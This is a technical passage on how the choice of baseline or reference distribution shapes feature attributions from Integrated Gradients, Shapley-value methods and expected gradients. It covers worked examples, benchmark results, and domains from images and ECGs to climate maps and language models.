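The zero vector failed because it represents a different image in each coding. It is black in the first network, so the black background gets no attribution, and white in the second, so the white strokes of the digit get none.

Kindermans and colleagues define the black image as a uniform image with the lowest pixel value in the data. This value falls from 0 to −1 when the coding changes, so each pixel's distance from the baseline stays the same.

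A baseline set to the lowest pixel value does not adjust correctly when a pattern is added to the image. Take two black pixels with values (0, 0) and add the pattern (0, 0.5). The pixels become (0, 0.5), but the lowest value is still 0, so the "black" baseline stays at (0, 0). The second pixel now differs from the baseline by 0.5, although it was originally black. Kindermans and colleagues added a checkered pattern to every image and adjusted the biases to cancel it, so no prediction changed. The checks still appeared in the attribution maps.

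They could even choose which false explanation to produce. For gradient × input, they chose a drawing of a cat as the attribution map s and solved (x + m) · ∂f/∂x = s for m. They then limited m to values between −0.3 and 0.3 so that the digit remained visible, and the resulting maps visibly showed a cat as the reason for recognising a digit. Integrated Gradients with either baseline also showed the cat.

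A constant shift in the input didn't change PatternAttribution's attributions because the method derives its reference from the covariance between a unit's inputs and its output. Covariance measures how two quantities vary together, and adding a constant to one of them doesn't change their covariance.

Plain gradients pass this test, but they still depend on the units of the input. If the rent model takes distance in metres instead of kilometres, its weight changes from −30 to −0.03, and the gradient for distance goes from larger in magnitude than the one for area to far smaller. Gradient × input is unaffected by the change of unit, because the distance value becomes 1,000 times larger as the weight becomes 1,000 times smaller, but it is not invariant to shifts.

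### Recoding the baseline with the input

A defender of Integrated Gradients can reply that the baseline is an input and needs the same recoding as every other input. Sundararajan and Najmi's axiom of affine scale invariance requires attributions to stay the same when someone shifts or rescales a feature, provided that the model and the baseline are adjusted to match. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) gives the example of a model that switches from Fahrenheit to Celsius. The input and the baseline still represent the same physical temperatures, so the attributions should not change.

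Sun and Sundararajan prove that Integrated Gradients satisfies this axiom. For a shift by m, the distance from the baseline stays the same, since (x + m) − (b + m) = x − b. Each point on the new line is an old point plus m, and the recoded model has the same gradient there as the original model had at the old point. Both factors in the formula are therefore unchanged. The argument allows m to differ between features, so it also covers checks and cats.

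For example, for the model x₁x₂ and the input (2, 3), the baseline (0, 0) gives attributions of (3, 3). Recoding the features as u₁ = x₁ + 1 and u₂ = x₂ changes the input to (3, 3) and the model to (u₁ − 1)u₂. If the baseline moves to (1, 0), the attributions are still (3, 3). If it stays at (0, 0), which was (−1, 0) in the old coding, they change to (4.5, 1.5). The total is 6 in both cases.

In *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, Tan (2022) tested on images whether shifting the baseline with the data restores the original attribution map. Tan considered the comparison by Kindermans and colleagues unfair because the black baseline moved with the data and the zero baseline did not. When Tan added 0.5 to every pixel and to the zero baseline, the original map returned. Tan reports that when the shift was cross-shaped, moving the baseline by the same pattern did not restore the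 map.

The second result conflicts with the algebra if the biases cancel the shift exactly, so one possible explanation is that they did not. Tan trained both fully connected and convolutional networks, and a convolutional layer applies the same bias at every position in the image, so its biases cannot cancel a shift that varies across positions.

Tan offers a different explanation, based on entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probabilities over the possible labels. Tan plotted the entropy for uniform images, in which every pixel has the same value, and found that the cross-shaped shift distorted the curve. But a uniform image in the new coding corresponds to a patterned image in the old one, so the curve would change even if recoding the baseline worked perfectly.

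The reply therefore works for Integrated Gradients, but only if the user knows how the coding changed. Someone who receives only the second MNIST network and leaves the software's default baseline at zero gets attributions measured from a white image. The reply doesn't work for gradient × input, which has no baseline to recode.

### When a zero matters to the prediction

A value of zero can carry important information. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, gives the example of a heart rate of zero, which means the heart has stopped. It calls such features pertinent negatives and argues that a good method should give them non-zero attributions.

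For their test, they built networks by hand in which some features are either 0 or 1, and a 0 changes the output by a set factor. They also trained ordinary networks on the same data. The table gives the mean squared error of the attributions over 1,000 inputs, averaged over five trials.

| Method | Hand-built networks | Trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 11.899 | 0.953 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.000 | 0.351 |
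| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.345 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 | 0.301 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.000 | 0.218 |
| LIME, linear | 0.000 | 0.247 |
| LIME, lasso | 0.004 | 0.230 |

Gradient × input assigns zero to any feature whose value is zero, even when that zero is meaningful. Lee and colleagues criticise this in their heart-rate example, but their benchmark has the same problem. They calculate the correct attribution by setting the feature to zero and recording how much the output changes. If the feature is already zero, the output does not change, so the benchmark treats zero as the correct attribution.

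A small model of the heart example shows where the errors come from. Let t be 1 if the heart beats and 0 if it has stopped, and let the risk be 1 + 4 · max(0, 1 − 10t), which is 1 for a beating heart and 5 for a stopped one. For the stopped heart, every method with a zero baseline returns 0, which the benchmark counts as correct. For the beating heart, the correct answer is 1 − 5 = −4, and Integrated Gradients returns it. Gradient × input returns 0 because the risk is flat around t = 1, so its error comes from relying on the local slope, not from assigning 0 to the stopped heart.

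With a baseline of 1, Integrated Gradients would attribute 5 − 1 = 4 to the stopped heart. A test of pertinent negatives needs a baseline like this, where the feature has its ordinary value.

The results for trained networks are much less certain. For every method, the standard deviation across the five trials was larger than the average error. The networks had also learned the task unevenly, with a mean squared prediction error of 1.1 and a standard deviation of 2.0.

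### A resting heartbeat as the baseline

*Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms* (Getnet, Tasissa and Dargie, 2026) replaces the zero baseline with a recording of the person sitting, because cardiologists already compare recordings with one taken at rest. An electrocardiogram records the heart's electrical activity, and no living heart produces a recording that is zero throughout.

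If the recordings start at different points in the heartbeat, Integrated Gradients would compare a peak in one with a flat stretch in the other. To prevent this, the method slides the resting recording through one full heartbeat and keeps the position that best matches the recording to explain. "Shift-invariant" refers to this alignment in time, not to adding a constant to the values, and the study does not test input invariance.

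Getnet and colleagues recorded 54 people during seven activities, from sitting to running, and used a network that recognised the activity with 98.5% accuracy. They divided each heartbeat into four equal parts and summed the attributions in each. The two middle parts, which roughly contain the T and P waves, almost always scored highest. The QRS complex, the tall spike that appears when the heart's main chambers contract, scored low.

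They explain this by noting that exercise changes the P and T waves more than the QRS complex. The choice of baseline also contributes. Where the QRS complex looks the same at rest and during exercise, it matches its baseline value and so gets a low score. That score supports the claim that the QRS complex changes little between rest and exercise, but not that the network ignores it.

The network's inputs also ran from 0 to 1 after preprocessing, so an all-zero baseline would have represented a flat line at the lowest reading rather than at zero voltage. The top of the spike would have been among the points farthest from that baseline. Getnet and colleagues do not report attributions from a zero baseline, so we can't tell from their results how much the resting baseline changed the ranking of the waves.

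## Choosing what counts as an absent feature

The baseline for an electrocardiogram could be a flat line or a resting heartbeat, and the mathematics of Integrated Gradients and Baseline Shapley gives no reason to prefer either. Researchers have defended four kinds of baseline: an input without signal, an input chosen to fit the user's question, a typical input, and a neutral point computed from the model.

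### An input without signal

Sundararajan and colleagues want the model's output at the baseline to be near zero. They also want the baseline to convey "a complete absence of signal", so that the attributions reflect properties of the input and not of the baseline.

Researchers usually represent an absent feature in a neural network with zero. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) justifies this by noting that if a network has no biases and its units return zero for an input of zero, an all-zero input produces an output of exactly zero for every class. The output is often close to zero in networks with biases too. The paper calls the choice "reasonable, although arbitrary". Lee and colleagues still use zero by default in their 2025 benchmark because people typically consider it neutral.

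An output near zero can mean that a model is undecided or that it is confident, depending on the number of possible labels and the output scale. If a model estimates the probability that a borrower will default, an output near 0 is a confident prediction of repayment, and the undecided value is 0.5. With 1,000 possible labels, an undecided classifier gives each a probability of 0.001, which is close to zero. If the borrower model's output is expressed in log-odds, the undecided value is exactly 0.

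The main objection is that a model may never have learned to handle an input with no signal. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) points out that black images and uniform random noise are both statistical outliers for most trained classifiers. The low score for "elephant" may then reflect how the network happens to extrapolate. The choice of input is also not unique, since black and noise both lack signal and can lead to different attributions.

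### A contrast that fits the question

*The Explanation Game*, which recommends choosing references to fit a question, has an example about hiring. A model recommends an applicant to a moving company only if the applicant is male and good at lifting. For a man who lifts well, the output is 1. Baseline Shapley gives these attributions from three possible references:

| Reference | Attribution of sex | Attribution of lifting |
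|---|---|---|
| A woman who lifts badly | ½ | ½ |
| A man who lifts badly | 0 | 1 |
| A woman who lifts well | 1 | 0 |

All three references have an output of 0. An auditor who suspects sex discrimination needs the last row, while a man turned down for the job needs the middle one. In the example's pool of applicants, no woman lifts well, so no reference drawn from the pool can provide the auditor's comparison. When *The Explanation Game* averages over the pool, sex gets only 0.05 and lifting 0.45.

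The other three kinds of baseline can also be read as contrasts with nothing recognisable, with the usual case, or with a case on the decision threshold. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) takes this view of three reference distributions and says that "each is the right answer to a different question".

The paper mostly assumes that people who ask for an explanation have a contrasting outcome in mind. Some do not, and even when they do, many inputs could have led to that outcome. A rejected borrower who asks why others got a loan could compare herself with any of thousands of successful applicants. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) recommends successful applicants who resemble her, because their situation is more within her reach. But someone must then decide how to measure resemblance, for instance whether €5,000 of income is a bigger difference than two years in a job.

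### Four baselines for one temperature map

Mamalakis and colleagues chose the four baselines in their climate experiment as contrasts of this kind. They took yearly temperature maps for 1850 to 2100 from 80 runs of a climate model. A network had to predict a year's global mean temperature, averaged over all 80 runs, from a single run's map of 10,512 grid cells. Natural fluctuations such as the El Niño cycle in the tropical Pacific differ from run to run, so the network had to separate them from the response to influences such as greenhouse gases.

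The network was small, with hidden layers of eight and five units. Mamalakis and colleagues trained it on 70 runs, and its average error on the other ten was 0.068 °C. For the 2022 map of one run, it predicted 15.4 °C.

| Baseline | Output (°C) | Total (°C) | Regions with the most importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | about 0 | 15.4 | The zone from 55° south to 55° north, and part of Antarctica |
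| Average map for 1850–1880 | 14.1 | 1.3 | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North and South America, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |
| Map for 2025 | 15.7 | −0.3 | Northern Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Average map for 2070–2100 | 18 | −2.6 | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |

When the baseline changed from 0 °C to each region's nineteenth-century temperatures, the Himalayas went from minor to very important, while many regions in the deep tropics lost their importance. The distance from the baseline, which is multiplied by the gradient, probably explains much of this. The deep tropics are far above 0 °C but much closer to their nineteenth-century temperatures. In the high Himalayas, yearly averages are not far from freezing, so they differ little from a baseline of 0 °C.

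Mamalakis and colleagues interpret the first map as evidence that the network has learned how heat stored in the tropics keeps the globe above 0 °C. The map doesn't establish this, because any model with positive weights on tropical temperatures would produce a similar one. An all-zero baseline in Celsius also represents only the freezing point of water. If the data were in kelvin, it would represent −273 °C and give a different split.

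Small attributions are more informative where the input is far from the baseline. High latitudes warmed strongly from 1850–1880 to 2022, yet they received almost no attribution. The eastern tropical Pacific did not stand out either, although the 2025 map had a strong pattern there from the El Niño cycle. The network must therefore respond weakly to these regions along the path. Mamalakis and colleagues suggest that large natural fluctuations make high latitudes unreliable predictors, and that the network has learned to disregard the El Niño cycle.

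They ran both Integrated Gradients and Deep SHAP, and the two methods gave almost identical maps whenever they shared a baseline. This is probably because the network was simple and the task close to linear, so it may not hold for larger models. In this experiment, the baseline mattered far more than the method. Comparing Integrated Gradients from zero with Deep SHAP from 1850–1880 would have made an effect of the baseline look like a disagreement between methods.

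### A typical input

An average input is a suitable baseline for users who want to know what is unusual about a case. A climate scientist who uses the average map as the baseline can see which places affected the prediction by differing from normal. Users can also easily calculate this baseline from the training data.

However, a typical case may not exist. Suppose a model gives half of all loan applicants a score of 0 and the other half a score of 1. The average output is 0.5, a score no applicant received. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* raises this objection to explanations that compare f(x) with the average output.

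Average inputs can be just as artificial. Shih, Tien and Karnin (2021) note in *GANMEX* that objects appear in different places in different photographs, so an average photograph often resembles a uniform image rather than a typical photograph.

What counts as "typical" also depends on the population. The average applicant, the average successful applicant and the average applicant from one city are different baselines, so the user still has to choose which one to compare against.

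### A neutral point computed from the model

Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020), in *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs*, choose the baseline according to the decision that the model's output is used to make. They call a value α neutral if the decision depends only on whether the output is above or below α. For a lender who rejects everyone with a default probability above 0.5, α is 0.5. The baseline should be an input for which the model outputs α, so that the attributions sum to the difference between a case's output and the threshold.

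Many inputs usually have that output. To choose among them, Izzo and colleagues require the features to be equally favourable. For a model that applies an increasing function to a weighted sum, the procedure is as follows:

1. Pick a number p between 0 and 1.
2. Give each feature with a positive weight the value that a fraction p of the data falls below.
3. Give each feature with a negative weight the value that a fraction 1 − p falls below.
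4. Raise p from 0 until the output reaches α.

The output rises continuously from its lowest value to its highest as p goes from 0 to 1, so some p must give α.

In the rent model, suppose floor areas are spread evenly from 20 to 100 square metres and distances from 0 to 10 kilometres. The baseline flat then has 20 + 80p square metres, lies 10 − 10p kilometres out and costs 100 + 1,900p euros. For a tenant with a budget of 860 euros, p is 0.4, so the baseline flat has 52 square metres and lies 6 kilometres out.

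The flat of 50 square metres at 4 kilometres gets −40 for area and +60 for distance when measured from that baseline. These sum to 20, the amount by which its rent of 880 exceeds her budget, and the excess is attributed to location. A flat of 43 square metres in the exact centre also costs 860, but using it as the baseline gives +140 for area and −120 for distance, so the excess is attributed to size. The requirement of equal favourability decides between the two baselines.

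For networks with several layers, Izzo and colleagues work backwards from the output and treat each unit as a small model. This produces one baseline for every chain of units from the first hidden layer to the output. The number of baselines is therefore the product of the layer widths, which is a million for three hidden layers of 100 units each.

They tested the method on 100 synthetic datasets and on data about credit-card defaults. On both, only the neutral baseline made the size of the log-odds fall steadily to zero as they removed features. This largely follows from how the baseline is defined, because an input with every feature at its neutral value has a probability of 0.5, which corresponds to log-odds of zero. They also replaced the top-ranked features with averages and retrained the network. By this measure, references drawn from the data did best on the synthetic datasets, and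 the neutral baseline did best on the credit-card data.

The method sets each feature separately and ignores correlations between them, so an applicant at the 40th percentile for age, income and years in the same job may be unlike any real person. The baseline also depends on the decision threshold. If the lender lowers the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4, every applicant's attributions change although the model has not. This is correct behaviour for someone who wants to understand the decision, but a nuisance for someone studying the model. Regression has no decision threshold, and Izzo and colleagues leave it to future work.

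*Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) trains baseline values on the model instead of deriving them from a threshold. Different starting values mostly led to the same baselines, which makes the search reliable but doesn't establish that these are the right baselines to compare against.

### Whether one baseline is enough for a classifier

Mamalakis and colleagues think that users have less need to choose among baselines in classification than in regression. In regression, they argue, the baseline provides the comparison in the user's question, but in classification the classes already provide it. A single uninformative baseline, at which every class is equally likely, should therefore be enough. In their view, the attributions would then depend only on the input.

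The last step fails even if the user asks about only one class, because several baselines can be uninformative and still lead to different splits.

Comparing two classes raises a further problem. Shih and colleagues use the example of a classifier for apples, oranges and bananas. Roundness helps to explain why a picture shows an apple, but not why it shows an apple rather than an orange. They argue that explaining the apple score minus the orange score does not solve this with a zero baseline, because the orange score stays near zero all the way from a black image to an apple.

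A model with three features makes this concrete. Let r stand for roundness, s for redness and t for orange colour, and let the apple score be r·s and the orange score r·t. An apple is (1, 1, 0) and an orange is (1, 0, 1). Integrated Gradients divides the difference r·s − r·t as follows:

| Baseline | Roundness | Redness | Orange colour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | ½ | ½ | 0 | 1 |
| An orange | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

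From zero, half of the credit goes to a feature that both fruits share. From the orange, all of it goes to colour.

For real images, Shih and colleagues define the ideal baseline as the closest realistic image from the other class. They produce it with a generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to make images that another cannot distinguish from real ones. They use the classifier under study to check whether a generated image belongs to the other class, and a penalty keeps the image close to the input. To explain why a digit is a 0 and not a 6, the generator keeps the part the two share, erases the top right of the 0 and closes the lower loop.

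They tested this on pictures of objects pasted onto background scenes. For two classes with the same scene but different objects, the attributions should fall on the object, and for the same object in two scenes they should fall on the background. The score is the average size of the attributions in the shared area divided by the average in the area that differs, so lower is better. These are the results for Integrated Gradients:

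| Baseline | Only the object differs | Only the scene differs |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.711 | 2.440 |
| Nearest training image of the other class | 0.850 | 1.254 |
| Random training images of the other class | 0.610 | 1.074 |
| Generated image | 0.459 | 1.027 |

The generated images did best in both cases. Even so, when only the scene differed, the shared object got slightly more attribution per pixel than the scene. The score also favours generated images because attribution is zero wherever the generator copies the input exactly, whatever the classifier does with those pixels. Part of the improvement therefore reflects how well the generator copies.

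*GANMEX* found that attributions from a zero baseline hardly changed with the target class on three image datasets. A user who asked "why not a 6?" and then "why not an 8?" would have seen nearly the same map both times.

The generator has to be trained using the classifier as well as the images. When Shih and colleagues replaced the classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, the maps from generated baselines degraded, as they should. The maps barely changed in this test when the generator had been trained independently of the classifier. The quality of the generated images depends on the number of classes, the number of images in each class and the image size.

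*Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (Vu, Vo and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument for microscope slides of tumours. The classifiers it studies divide a slide into patches and turn each patch into a list of learned numbers. A baseline of zeros can carry an unintended meaning, an average patch leans towards the most common class, and a random patch may belong to the same class as the slide. The method instead draws baseline patches from 30 slides of the opposite class, such as healthy tissue for a slide with a tumour.

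The published scores do not test the choice of baseline, because every method that needs a baseline used the same one. On breast-cancer slides, Integrated Gradients with opposite-class patches as the baseline scored 0.891 with one classifier and 0.962 with another, where higher is better. The plain gradient, which has no baseline, scored 0.893 and 0.961. The new method scored 0.950 and 0.965, but it also attributes a different quantity, the squared distance between the class scores of the slide and the baseline.

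A single uninformative baseline is therefore defensible when the question is why a classifier chose a label rather than recognising nothing. When the question is why it chose one label over another, knowing the two labels does not determine which input to use as the baseline.

### Images

Each of the usual image baselines removes something different from a photograph.

| Baseline | What it removes | What the map hides or exaggerates |
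|---|---|---|
| Black | Light | Hides dark objects |
| Blurred copy | Fine detail | Hides smooth areas and exaggerates edges |
| Most distant image | Nothing in particular | Gives similar mid-grey pixels opposite baselines |
| Random noise | Pattern | Hides pixels that happen to match the noise |

A blurred copy of the image is an appealing baseline because people also think of blurring as removing information. But a clear sky looks the same after blurring, so it gets almost no attribution. On photographs of apples and oranges, *GANMEX* found that blurred baselines tended to highlight the edges of the fruit, which wrongly suggested that the classifier relied on shape. All-zero and maximum-value baselines often highlighted the background. The user must also choose the blur's strength, and a very strong blur turns the photograph into a nearly uniform image.

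The most distant image is designed to avoid the blind spot. With pixel values from 0 to 1, it gives every pixel below ½ the value 1 and every pixel above ½ the value 0, so each pixel is at least ½ away from its baseline. The result looks like a high-contrast negative of the photograph. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* objects that such an image still contains a lot of information about the original and so does not represent absence. Similar pixels can also get very different attributions. Two neighbours with values of 0.49 and 0.51 differ from their baselines by −0.51 and +0.51, so with equal average gradients they get attributions of opposite sign.

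Uniform noise is not biased towards any colour, but in any one noise image some pixels will be close to the photograph by chance and so receive little attribution. These pixels differ between draws, which is a reason to average over many. Gaussian noise centred on the photograph also requires choosing a spread. If the spread is small, the baseline is nearly the photograph, and the attributions describe only small changes around it.

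### Tables

In a table, zero can mean different things in different columns. *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (Haug, Zürn and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a category coded as 0, 1, 2 or 3, where 0 is one of the categories and not a missing value. For a yes-or-no feature, zero usually means absence, but a zero baseline then gives every "no" an attribution of zero, even if a loan was refused because the applicant had no guarantor.

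The mean works as a baseline for quantities such as income, although a few very rich applicants can pull it far above what most people earn. It makes no sense for a category coded as a number, since averaging "renter" (1) and "homeowner" (3) gives 2, the code for a different category.

The median is not affected by a few extreme values, but using it as the baseline can hide the effect of common ones. If 90% of applicants have never missed a payment, the median number of missed payments is 0. A clean record then gets no attribution, even if it was decisive for the model's output. With the mean as the baseline, it would get some attribution. A row of medians, like a row of means, may also combine values that never occur together.

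Haug and colleagues compared six kinds of baseline on five datasets with four methods: KernelSHAP, Deep SHAP, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients. They replaced the most highly attributed features with random noise and measured how much the model's accuracy fell. Constant, blurred, Gaussian and training-sample baselines did well on average. Uniform noise and the most distant row often did little better than a random baseline, possibly because both can lie far from any real data.

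No baseline was best everywhere. The good result for constant baselines is weak evidence about zero in raw data, because Haug and colleagues had standardised the continuous features, which made zero the average. Blurring makes little sense for a table, where neighbouring columns may be unrelated, so they had to average over 1,000 random column orders. The outcome was almost identical to that of a constant baseline.

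### Language models

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. A token can therefore be made absent by setting its embedding to zero, replacing it with a special token or removing it from the text. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of university course notes, lists zero embeddings, padding tokens, mask tokens, the average embedding and random text as options, and tells students to always justify their choice.

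Sundararajan and colleagues use an all-zero embedding as the baseline for text, although no actual text has one. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zero is the limit of unimportance. They used this baseline successfully with a question classifier and a translation system.

*Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports that the zero baseline performs poorly in large language models. Points close to zero are unlike anything in the training data, and the gradients there are large, so they dominate the integral. In one example, tokens early in the text got disproportionate credit and obscured the decisive word, "Columbia". Checking that the attributions sum to f(x) − f(b) would not reveal this problem, because the large gradients near zero contribute to that difference.

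Padding tokens are fillers that bring texts to the same length. The Bau Lab notes describe them as representing "no information". However, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that autoregressive models, which predict one token after another, never learn to treat padding or a zero embedding as missing information.

The paper instead uses the mask token of a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked tokens at any position, so the mask is a learned representation of missing information. This is a good reason to use the mask as the baseline, but a weaker one for following the path from the mask to the input. Tokens are normally either masked or unmasked in training, so an embedding halfway between a mask and a word is also unlike what the model was trained on.

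Zero did better than the mask in an experiment with a different kind of model. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues, 2025) compared zero, mask, padding and average embeddings in a version of RoBERTa that rates how strongly a text expresses agency, the capacity to set and pursue goals. The comparison used 4,735 texts: 1,600 tweets about COVID-19, 1,500 sentences from film reviews, 1,335 sentences about verbal aggression and 300 very short tweets. Integrated Gradients ran with 300 steps for the first two tests in the table and with 50 to 1,000 steps for the third.

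| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Change in output after removing the top-ranked words, or everything else | Mask significantly worse, the other three about equal |
| Output at the baseline, ideally zero | Zero best, except for some texts of 10 to 20 tokens |
| Completeness residual relative to f(x) − f(b) | Mask best, zero close behind, padding and average worst |

Aghababaei and colleagues call the overall dependence on the baseline weak and recommend the zero baseline. The mask baseline had the most accurate sum but the least faithful ranking of words, so choosing a baseline by its residual would have led to the worst explanations. The difference between RoBERTa and the diffusion model may come from their training. RoBERTa was trained with only a small share of its tokens masked, so a baseline that masks every word is far from its training inputs.

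Software can also set the baseline without the researcher noticing. For one method, *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) used a baseline in which every token ID was 0. This differs from a zero embedding because ID 0 belongs to an actual token. Among the models studied, that token is an exclamation mark in Phi-2 and a marker for unknown text in Llama-2, so the Phi-2 baseline was a row of exclamation marks. For Integrated Gradients, the study used Captum's default.

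Deleting words avoids artificial tokens, but the shorter text has its own meaning. For example, deleting "not" from "They are not lazy" reverses the claim. Deletion also shifts all later words to new positions.

A language model still produces an output when every word of its prompt is removed, and *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) uses that output as its reference point. It scores each shortened prompt by how similar the model's answer is to its answer to the full prompt, so the attributions should add up to 1 minus the score of the empty prompt. Because language models usually choose their words partly at random, the same shortened prompt can get a different score each time. The intermediate terms in the Shapley sum then no longer cancel, and completeness fails. *llmSHAP* restores completeness by storing the first answer to each shortened prompt and reusing it, which also makes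 the reference point a single random answer to the empty prompt.

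## Averaging over many baselines

A user who has no good reason to choose one baseline can compute attributions from many baselines and average them. The baselines and their weights form a reference distribution, which might be the training data, a sample of successful applicants or a set of noise images. Averaging reduces the influence of each baseline, but the attributions then depend on the reference distribution.

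### Expected gradients and SHAP's background data

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, introduced expected gradients, the average of Integrated Gradients over a reference distribution D:

EGᵢ = E_b[IGᵢ(x; b)] = E_b,α[(xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + α(x − b))].

Here E stands for an average, b is drawn from D, and α is uniform between 0 and 1. The second form can be estimated by averaging over random baselines and random points on the lines from them to the input, as GradientShap does. Erion and colleagues use the training data as D. They wanted a fast method because they also penalised undesirable attributions while training a network, such as attributions that differ greatly between neighbouring pixels. One draw per training step was enough, since the errors average out over many steps.

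SHAP averages over background data, a set of K rows z¹, …, zᴷ. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, write the value of a set S of features as

v(S) = (1/K) · Σₖ f(x_S, zᵏ_rest),

so the features in S keep their values from x and the others take theirs from a background row. The Shapley formula only adds and subtracts values of v. The result is therefore the same as computing Baseline Shapley from each row separately and averaging.

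As with any complete method averaged over baselines, the attributions sum to f(x) − E_b[f(b)]. Erion and colleagues say their attributions sum to the output itself, but their formula subtracts the average output over D.

For the product x₁x₂ and the input (2, 3), the baselines (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) gave x₁ attributions of 3, 1.5, 4 and 2. Their average is 2.625. For x₂ the average of 3, 4.5, 2 and 3 is 3.125. Other weights give other results:

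| Baselines, equally weighted | Average output | Attributions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) | 0.25 | (2.625, 3.125) | 5.75 |
| (1, 0), (1, 1) | 0.5 | (1.75, 3.75) | 5.5 |
| (0, 0), (1, 1) | 0.5 | (2.5, 3) | 5.5 |

Averaging attributions over several baselines generally gives a different result from using the average baseline. The average of (0, 0) and (1, 1) is (½, ½), and that single baseline gives attributions of (2.625, 3.125), while averaging the attributions from the two baselines gives (2.5, 3). For this product, each attribution differs by half the covariance of the two features in the reference distribution, which is ⅛ here. In a linear model, the two procedures give the same attributions.

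### What averaging repairs

Averaging reduces the blind spot at the baseline value, since a feature that matches one baseline can still get credit from the others. In the product, x₁ gets 0 from the baseline (2, 0) and 3 from (0, 0), so its average with equal weights is 1.5.

Averaging only partly fixes the problem when most of the reference data share the feature's value. Suppose 90% of applicants have never missed a payment, and a clean record raises a score by 4 points compared with a record that has missed payments. The clean record then gets an average attribution of 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 points.

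Averaging can also create a blind spot that none of the individual baselines has. In the rent model, the area of a 60 square metre flat gets an attribution of +400 against a baseline flat of 40 square metres and −400 against one of 80. The average is zero, although area affects the rent in both comparisons. In a linear model, the average attribution is zero for every feature whose value equals its average across the baselines.

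Averaging also reduces the effect of chance matches, such as those between a photograph and a single noise image. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) recommends averaging because it makes any one baseline less likely to dominate, and *FRInGe* (2026) describes expected gradients as more stable in practice. In Erion and colleagues' benchmark on synthetic data, expected gradients beat Integrated Gradients on 17 of 18 scores. The margins were small, such as 3.731 against 3.667, and because the 18 scores are related, they are weaker evidence than 18 separate experiments.

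Averaging still requires choosing a distribution of baselines. According to *A General Taylor Framework*, a common choice is Gaussian noise centred on the input. Baselines can also be drawn from the training data, so that a photograph is compared with other photographs. *IG2* (2024), which uses a different path from Integrated Gradients, draws its references from classes other than the photograph's own. References from unrelated classes made the attributions cover the whole object but added noise. They worked well for objects on a plain background, but related classes were better when the picture contained other objects.

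Sometimes a single baseline is the right choice. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) considers analysts who want to know why a second forecast differs from the first. If they use the first run's inputs as the only baseline, the attributions add up to the difference between the two forecasts, which is what they want to explain. Averaging over a broader distribution of baselines would make the attributions add up to the gap between the second forecast and an average forecast instead.

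### A limit on the effect of the reference distribution

Suppose a user replaces the reference distribution P with Q. A short argument limits how much the attribution of feature i can change:

1. Fix the model and the input, and let a(b) be the feature's attribution from the single baseline b. Its average under P is Σ P(b) · a(b).
2. Replacing P with Q takes weight away from some baselines and gives the same amount to others. This amount is the total variation distance, d = ½ · Σ |P(b) − Q(b)|. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no baseline in common.
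3. The weight taken away contributed between d · min a and d · max a to the average. The weight added contributes an amount between the same limits.
4. The attribution therefore changes by at most d · (max a − min a).

The change is at most the total variation distance between P and Q times the range (maximum minus minimum) of the feature's attribution over single baselines that have weight in P or Q.

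Between the first two distributions in the table, two baselines lose a weight of ¼ each and the other two gain ¼ each, so d = ½. The attribution of x₁ ranges from 1.5 to 4 over the four baselines, so the limit on its change is ½ × 2.5 = 1.25. The actual change, from 2.625 to 1.75, is 0.875. The change equals the limit when all the weight that moves goes from the baseline with the highest attribution to the one with the lowest. The same argument applies to the total, with the range of f(b) in place of the range of a(b). Here the limit is 0.5, and the total changes by 0.25.

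Replacing one of 100 equally weighted background rows can change an attribution by at most 1% of its range across single baselines, but that range may be large. From the baseline (10, 0), the product's attributions are (−12, 18). If this row replaces one (0, 0) row among 100, the attribution of x₁ falls by 0.15. Whoever chooses the reference data can therefore influence the reported attributions.

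### The error from a finite sample

Software usually averages over a sample of the reference distribution. The limit above doesn't help much in judging the resulting error, because two random samples of 100 rows from continuous data will normally have no row in common, so d = 1 even if their averages are nearly identical.

If a feature's attribution has standard deviation σ across single baselines, its average over K independently drawn baselines has standard error σ/√K. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many baselines.

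For the four equally weighted baselines, σ is 0.96 for x₁, and 100 draws give a standard error of 0.096. The standard error is 0.15 for expected gradients with one random point per baseline, because the position of the point adds noise.

Rankings can be less reliable than the attributions themselves. In this example, the attribution to x₂ exceeds the attribution to x₁ by 0.5 on average, but the difference has a standard deviation of 1.8 across single baselines. x₁ wrongly ranks first in about 7% of samples with 25 draws and in roughly 0.25% of samples with 100 draws.

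SHAP's additivity check does not reveal this error, because it can pass with any background rows, however unrepresentative.

### Marginal and conditional replacement

SHAP usually uses marginal replacement, which takes the values of absent features from a background row regardless of the present features' values. Conditional replacement takes them only from cases that match the present features.

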